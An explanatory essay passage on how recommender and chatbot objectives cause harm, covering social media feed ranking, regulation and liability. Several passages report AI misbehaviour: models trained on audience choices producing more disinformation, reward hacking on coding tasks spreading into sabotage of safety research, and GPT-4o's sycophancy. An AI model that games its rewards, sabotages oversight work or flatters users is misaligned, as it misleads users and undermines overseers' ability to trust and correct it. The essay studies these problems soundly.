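A company could also train a chatbot to win customers instead of approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the chosen messages. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons for choosing. Another language model then checked new messages for harmful content,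 and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

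Most of the rates rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The abstract makes the increases sound larger by reporting them as relative changes. For example, its 188.6% increase in disinformation in posts is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation, even though the two results come from different models.

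Disinformation in posts rose from 1.7% to about 5% for Qwen and fell from 7.8% to about 5% for Llama, although both models were trained for the same audience. The effect of an objective can therefore depend on the model a firm starts with. Perhaps the audience's choices moved both models towards a similar rate, but two models are too few to tell.

Qwen's sales pitches fit a trade-off between success and honesty less well. With the simpler training method, which used only the winning messages, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the model's win rate against its old version was only 0.08 points above even. If the extra false claims had been winning customers, the gain would probably have been larger. The claims may be a side effect of training that the audience never rewarded. The rise may also be noise, since it amounts to about five more pitches in 1,024.

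In the one comparison El and Zou made with people, participants chose the sales pitches Llama wrote after the training over those it wrote before in 520 of 925 cases. This supports the claim that the training improved persuasion, but it doesn't show that the false claims caused the preference.

### Behaviour that spreads beyond the reward

X's ranker can only estimate how likely a user is to take each action on a fixed list, so a bad weight on replies affects which posts people see and little else. A chatbot can apply what it has learned in any conversation, so a flawed reward in one task can cause harm in another, where no one rewarded the harmful behaviour.

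Williams and colleagues found some evidence of this. Harmful behaviour that the model learned on one topic consistently appeared on other topics in the same setting, and often in different settings too. El and Zou cite related work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on narrow sets of unsafe examples and found that the models became harmful or deceptive on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to how companies train their products. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training process where those tricks worked. The reward taught the model to cheat, and the model generalized from cheating to a broader tendency to do harm. It misbehaved even in situations where cheating on a programming test would gain it nothing, including by sabotaging safety research.

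The researchers partly separated these two steps. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the cheating were the same in both cases, so the spread must have depended on what the model learned about the meaning of cheating. Closing the loopholes in the tasks would also have prevented the spread, because the model would have had no cheating to generalize from. The wider harm therefore required both the reward and the generalization, and there is no single answer to how much each contributed.

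When a chatbot does something harmful that earns no reward in that situation, the behaviour can look purely learned even if it started with a flawed reward for something else. GPT-4o may have become sycophantic because users gave a thumbs-up to answers that encouraged impulsive decisions, or because they approved of harmless flattery, which the model then extended to riskier subjects. OpenAI could investigate this by checking which conversations had earned the approval, but its published account doesn't include that analysis.

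## Where should interventions be aimed?

Changing the label alone removed most of the measured racial bias in the hospital score. Feeds are rarely so easy to repair, because several causes can act together and the firm may lose money by fixing them. A remedy also has to change something the harm depends on. If a model already predicts angry replies correctly, retraining it won't reduce the reward for them.

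### Rewarding something other than engagement

When the objective is at fault, the firm needs something else to reward. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, ranked people's X feeds by the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues had used. A language model rated each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value, and each value had a weight between −1 and 1:

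score = Σ wᵢ · vᵢ

This looks like X's formula, but v is the strength of a value instead of the probability of an action such as a reply, and the user can set the weights. Suppose the holiday photo from the first section scores 4 for caring, while the politician's post scores 2 for caring, 5 for the security of society and 4 for power. A user who weights caring at 1 and power at −0.5 gives the photo 4 points and the politician 0. A user who cares only about the security of society gives the photo 0 and the politician 5.

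The researchers showed people two unlabelled versions of their own X feed, one in the platform's order and one ranked by values, and asked them to identify the one ranked by values. When the ranking used a single value that mattered to the participant, 141 people chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Another 250 people set the weight given to each value themselves. They recognized the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight and 61.5% if they had changed several.

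The experiments show that people can recognize such a feed but didn't measure whether anyone was better off with it. Among people who could adjust all 19 weights, the new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06). A random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero, so this result doesn't justify Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' inference that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see.

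Ranking by values may also do little about hostility. A furious post about child poverty can express a strong commitment to caring and equality, so it would rise in the feed of someone who holds those values. The value closest to civility, "interpersonal conformity" (avoiding upsetting or harming others), was the only one that participants recognized less than half the time, though only 17 people saw a feed ranked by it. A firm worried about hostile posts would probably do better to detect and demote them, as Piccardi and colleagues did.

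Another possible objective is bridging, which promotes posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 60% of left-wing readers and 2% of right-wing readers approve of one post, and 25% and 20% approve of another. The first post has the higher average approval, 31% to 22.5%. If the ranker multiplies the two rates instead, the second post scores higher, 5% to 1.2%. X's Community Notes uses a related method to decide which user-written corrections to display.

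The evidence for bridging in feeds is modest. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, neither the ranker based on approval from both parties nor the one that only promoted bridging posts had a significant effect on polarization by itself. Bridging also requires the firm to decide which divide matters, since a post that left and right both approve of may still insult a third group.

Surveys of what users want work better when users regret what they clicked on. They work less well when the harm falls on other people, since the Twitter users who chose which tweets to see kept the ones attacking their opponents. Bridging or a direct penalty for hostility suits that case better, because neither depends on readers wanting to avoid hostile posts.

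A penalty for harm can also have no effect at all. In the model in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who ignore its recommendations may find some elsewhere:

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) · h

Here h is the harmful items' share of everything that appeals to the user. If h never changes, the platform minimizes harm by maximizing clicks, so a penalty of any size leaves its best recommendations the same.

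Now suppose the user's tastes can shift. One set of recommendations gets clicks 80% of the time and leaves h at 5%, so the chance of harm is 1%. A second set gets clicks 85% of the time but draws the user's tastes towards harmful material until h reaches 10%, which raises the chance of harm to 1.5%. A platform that assumed h would stay at 5% would expect the second set to cause less harm (0.75%) and would choose it even with a penalty for harm in its objective. In simulations based on film ratings, methods that allowed for changing tastes did up to 77% better than simpler ones.

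### Repairing the learned model

If the predictions are at fault, a firm can train several models on the same objective, check how many harmful posts each one shows, and deploy the one that shows the fewest. Suppose ten equally accurate models show between 9 and 13 hostile posts per 100. Choosing the lowest instead of an average one would remove about two hostile posts per 100, but would require nine extra training runs. The firm should check the chosen model again on new data, because the lowest of ten results is partly luck. Nobody has shown that this method reduces harm in a live feed.

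Limiting how far ahead a system plans could stop it from gaining by changing its users. Pinterest's test showed that the planning horizon strongly affects a live recommender, although it didn't measure harm. A ranker like X's scores one post at a time and has no horizon to shorten. For that kind of feed, the firm would have to look for long-run effects in its release process, where it picks the version that brings users back.

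Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting users' preferences is more selective, because it can leave a long horizon in place. So far only simulations support it, and in them the long-horizon system lost much of its engagement. Both remedies target learned behaviour, but they work by changing what the system is rewarded for.

### Changing what users and creators do

Users can teach a feed what they want by declining to engage with other items. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a thoughtful system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive system 1 determines for how long. The algorithm optimizes for the longest engagement. It can offer a tempting item, a, which keeps everyone engaged longer, or item b, which would benefit this user more.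 Enough other users really prefer a that the algorithm offers it by default.

By refusing a, the user reveals a preference for b. This gives up a benefit of r(a) now and brings the larger benefit r(b) from the next item onwards. If the user multiplies benefits by γ for each step of delay, refusing is worthwhile when γ · r(b) is greater than r(a), which is the same as:

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

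The left side is the user's planning horizon, roughly the number of items they think ahead. Someone with a shorter horizon keeps accepting the tempting items, so the algorithm keeps offering them.

A button that takes a little effort to press, such as "not interested", reduces the foresight the user needs. The user can press it and still sometimes watch the tempting item, so they give up less to send the message than they would by refusing the item outright. The table assumes that b is worth 10 and holds the user half as long as a, and that pressing the button lowers the user's payoff by 1.

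| Benefit of the tempting item | Horizon needed without a button | Horizon needed with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Steering takes the most foresight when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. Each poor choice then does little harm, but the harm adds up over months of use.

Shirali's result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves. In a real feed, the button's effect also depends on the firm. X gives "not interested" a large negative weight, but it could reduce that weight at any time.

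More detailed controls take more work to use. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) let 15 Bluesky users describe the feed they wanted in plain language. A language model turned each description into a list of sources and rules, then scored posts against them. Over several weeks, participants found new material and filtered out toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. Fifteen people are too few to predict how many users would make that effort. People who scroll on impulse may also be the least likely to plan a feed.

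Controls that affect only future recommendations don't undo the effects of earlier ones. In an experiment on X, people who switched off the ranking kept following accounts it had introduced. A platform could list the accounts a user had found through recommendations and offer to unfollow them all at once. The experiment makes this option worth testing but doesn't show that it would reverse any change in opinion. To find out, a platform could offer this option to a random half of the people who switch to a chronological feed.

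Creator pay matters when the supply of harmful posts is the problem. YouTube, for example, could have stopped sharing revenue with extremist channels without changing its recommender. The complaints from BuzzFeed and Polish parties suggest publishers respond to what a platform rewards. But parties want votes, so a change in pay would hardly affect them. And when a platform pays by the view, creators earn more by making what its ranking promotes.

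### Changing what the firm gains

Changing a firm's owner doesn't necessarily change its objective. Twitter was sold in 2022, and X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Subscriptions would remove the need to hold people's attention for advertisers, but a firm earns as much from a subscriber who quarrels every evening as from a contented one, as long as both renew. The experiment that removed advertisements from some Facebook users' feeds doesn't test a change of revenue model, because the company still earned its money from advertising.

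Liability makes harm expensive for a firm regardless of who owns it. On 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in a New Mexico case, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

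A much larger case ended in August. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 52 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta will also restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps, and *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) adds that the company will limit likes for teenagers. A federal judge approved the deal the same day.

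The payment changes Meta's incentives, and the time limits change the surroundings. A time limit reduces a teenager's exposure to everything in the feed, so it helps whether the harm comes from the objective or the model, but the content they see in the remaining hour can be just as hostile as before.

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals more directly with recommenders. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create, including those from recommender design, and Article 35 requires effective measures against those risks. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, broke the law. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide revenue of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design'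 a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance had reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists personalized recommendation among the features at fault.

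A third finding, on 6 November, concerned TikTok's "rabbit holes". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The harm comes from repetition, so each video may be acceptable on its own. A formula that scores one video at a time can't account for that harm unless someone adds a term for it. The finding was still preliminary in mid-November.

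### Diagnosing a feed that promotes hostile posts

If a firm finds that 12 of every 100 posts in its feed are hostile, its staff should start with the tests that take little effort and those that could make later tests unnecessary.

| Step | Test | Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the live feed against what the written rules should produce | They differ | A bug | Correct the code |
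| 2 | Count hostile posts among the candidates, before ranking | About 12 in 100 | Followed accounts, creators or the search for candidates | Change the search, offer a reset of followed accounts, or revise creator pay |
| 3 | Compare predicted and actual reactions, including to a random sample of low-ranked posts | Hostile posts get fewer than predicted | The learned model | Correct the data and retrain, or deploy another model |
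| 4 | Re-score stored posts with new weights and the same predictions | Hostile posts fall | The objective | Change the weights or the label |
| 5 | Ask users about the posts they reacted to | They regret reacting | The label | Train on reactions that users endorse |
| 5 | The same | They wanted the posts | A conflict between readers and other people | Penalize hostility or try bridging |
| 6 | Run the repair for several months with a random group of users | An early loss disappears | A launch metric that looks too soon | Lengthen launch tests |
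| 6 | The same | The loss persists | The business goal | Change the firm's incentives |

In this invented case, the code works as written. Hostile posts make up 5 of every 100 candidates, and the ranking raises their share to 12 per 100. The model predicts a 4% chance of a reply for hostile posts, and they get one 3.9% of the time, so its predictions are about right. When staff cut the reply weight from 5 to 1, hostile posts fall from 12 to 7 per 100. The objective is therefore the main cause.

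Cutting the weight would also demote conversations between friends. In the survey, users say they regret most of their replies to strangers' political posts but few of their replies to friends. Staff therefore train the model to predict only replies that users are glad to have written, and restore the weight to 5. Hostile posts fall to 6 and friends' posts keep their places. In a live test, time on the site drops by 1% in the first two weeks but recovers within three months. The firm should release the change and stop judging such changes on two weeks of data.

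The results won't always be so clear. If hostile posts got replies only 3% of the time, the model and the objective would both contribute to the problem. The effect of fixing one could then depend on whether the other was also fixed, as in the two-by-two experiment, so staff should test each fix alone and both together. The ranking may also have led creators to make the 5 hostile candidates, if they have learned that anger gets replies. Only a long test across a whole country would reveal that effect.

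### Incentives first or metrics first?

Reformers disagree about whether to start with the firm's objective or with what the system learned. Some expect firms to undo or water down any technical repair that costs them money. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, calls for binding rules and an end to "tinkering around the edges". James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the Meta settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works".

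Two cases from Facebook's history support this view, and the company had a technical remedy in both. Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the reshare fix if it materially reduced the company's engagement metric, and Facebook dropped its emergency measures against election misinformation in the months after the 2020 election.

Opponents reply that a firm with better incentives still has to decide what to measure. Kleinberg and colleagues' benevolent platform has this problem. So did the firms that rewarded clickbait without realizing it was driving users away.

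TikTok's 2025 risk report is a more recent example. The company uses "dispersion" models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos that break no rules but could do harm through repetition. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the report never states how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium partly because of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Those removals don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies only to videos that TikTok leaves up. The report measures user controls by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the controls help.

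TikTok wrote that report under a law that allows fines of billions of dollars, but still chose measures that didn't fit the harm. Those who blame incentives could answer that TikTok had not yet been fined and that a vague report suited the company. Either way, the threat of a fine wasn't enough to get a useful metric from the company.

The evidence suggests that the right order of interventions depends on whether the harm is profitable. If it costs the firm money in the long run, as clickbait did, a better metric can work without any change in incentives. But managers will have a reason to reject even a good repair when the harm is profitable, so incentives have to change first. Only the firm can run the six-month or two-year test that distinguishes these cases, which is a good argument for requiring firms to run it and publish the results.

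A regulator could also combine the two approaches by attaching a penalty to a specific outcome. Isola argues that TikTok's measures should be judged by how often, and for how long, users get harmful runs of similar videos. An auditor could watch one video about loneliness on a new account and count how many of the next 50 share its theme. This count would give engineers a target, but it would also be a proxy, and TikTok could pass by alternating sad videos with cat videos. The auditor would therefore need to count over days as well as within one session.

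### Will a repair survive a better model?

A more capable learner finds more ways to raise its score, including harmful ones. If the objective rewards harm, fixing only the model may help only until the next upgrade. In the invented two-by-two experiment, restoring the old model removed 4 harmful posts per 100, and upgrading again would bring them back. With the alternative objective, the same upgrade added only 1 per 100.

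The experiments with flawed rewards and Krueger and colleagues' news simulation both support this argument, because in each the problems came from the more capable learners. Both used artificial settings, but the reasoning applies to any feed in which hostile posts draw more of what the firm rewards.

It doesn't apply to harm that comes from mistakes. If a ranker wrongly predicts that a user will enjoy political quarrels, a better model will show fewer of them under the same objective. The engagement feed on Bluesky may have amplified outrage partly because it used other people's likes as a crude guide to each participant's taste. Stronger models can also have their own safeguards. The strongest of the three models that re-ranked YouTube's suggestions didn't promote extreme videos even when the prompt asked only for personalization.

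Changing the objective may not be a lasting fix either. A bridging score or a hostility penalty usually depends on a classifier. A stronger ranker will find posts that the classifier misjudges, and creators will look for them too. Kuaishou's recommender similarly exploited the errors of its scoring model. A firm that adopts a better objective should check it against new survey answers or human ratings after each major upgrade, and expect to revise it.

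### Effects that nobody chose

Nobody at X decided to show a particular user a particular politician's post, and laws differ in how much this matters.

Under the Digital Services Act, it matters little whether a harm comes from the objective a firm chose or from what its system learned. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". TikTok has to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes in either case. A regulator can therefore act before anyone has worked out the cause, though the platform still needs to know the cause to choose a repair that works.

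In the United States, the question also affects whether the government may regulate a feed at all. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. The majority treated a platform's choices about which posts to display, made under its own standards, as protected expression, but did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool works out what counts as hateful. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without answering that question.

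If courts protected only what people had chosen, legislatures might find it easier to regulate a feed's learned predictions than the weights the firm chose. That would be awkward, because the best-documented harms come from weights and labels. But a reply weight may not express anything. It gives the same points for a reply to a socialist as for a reply to a conservative, so a court could regard it as a business setting with no message.

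Liability can also discourage firms from looking for the cause of a harm. According to Lecher, the states argued that Meta knew its products contributed to social media addiction. The worked diagnosis would give a firm the same kind of knowledge, since by the fourth step it would have written proof that its own weights had more than doubled the number of hostile posts. If a court penalizes firms only for harms they knew about, a cautious lawyer might advise against running the diagnosis. Article 34 reduces that temptation by making the assessment compulsory, but TikTok's report shows that a firm can produce one while disclosing little.
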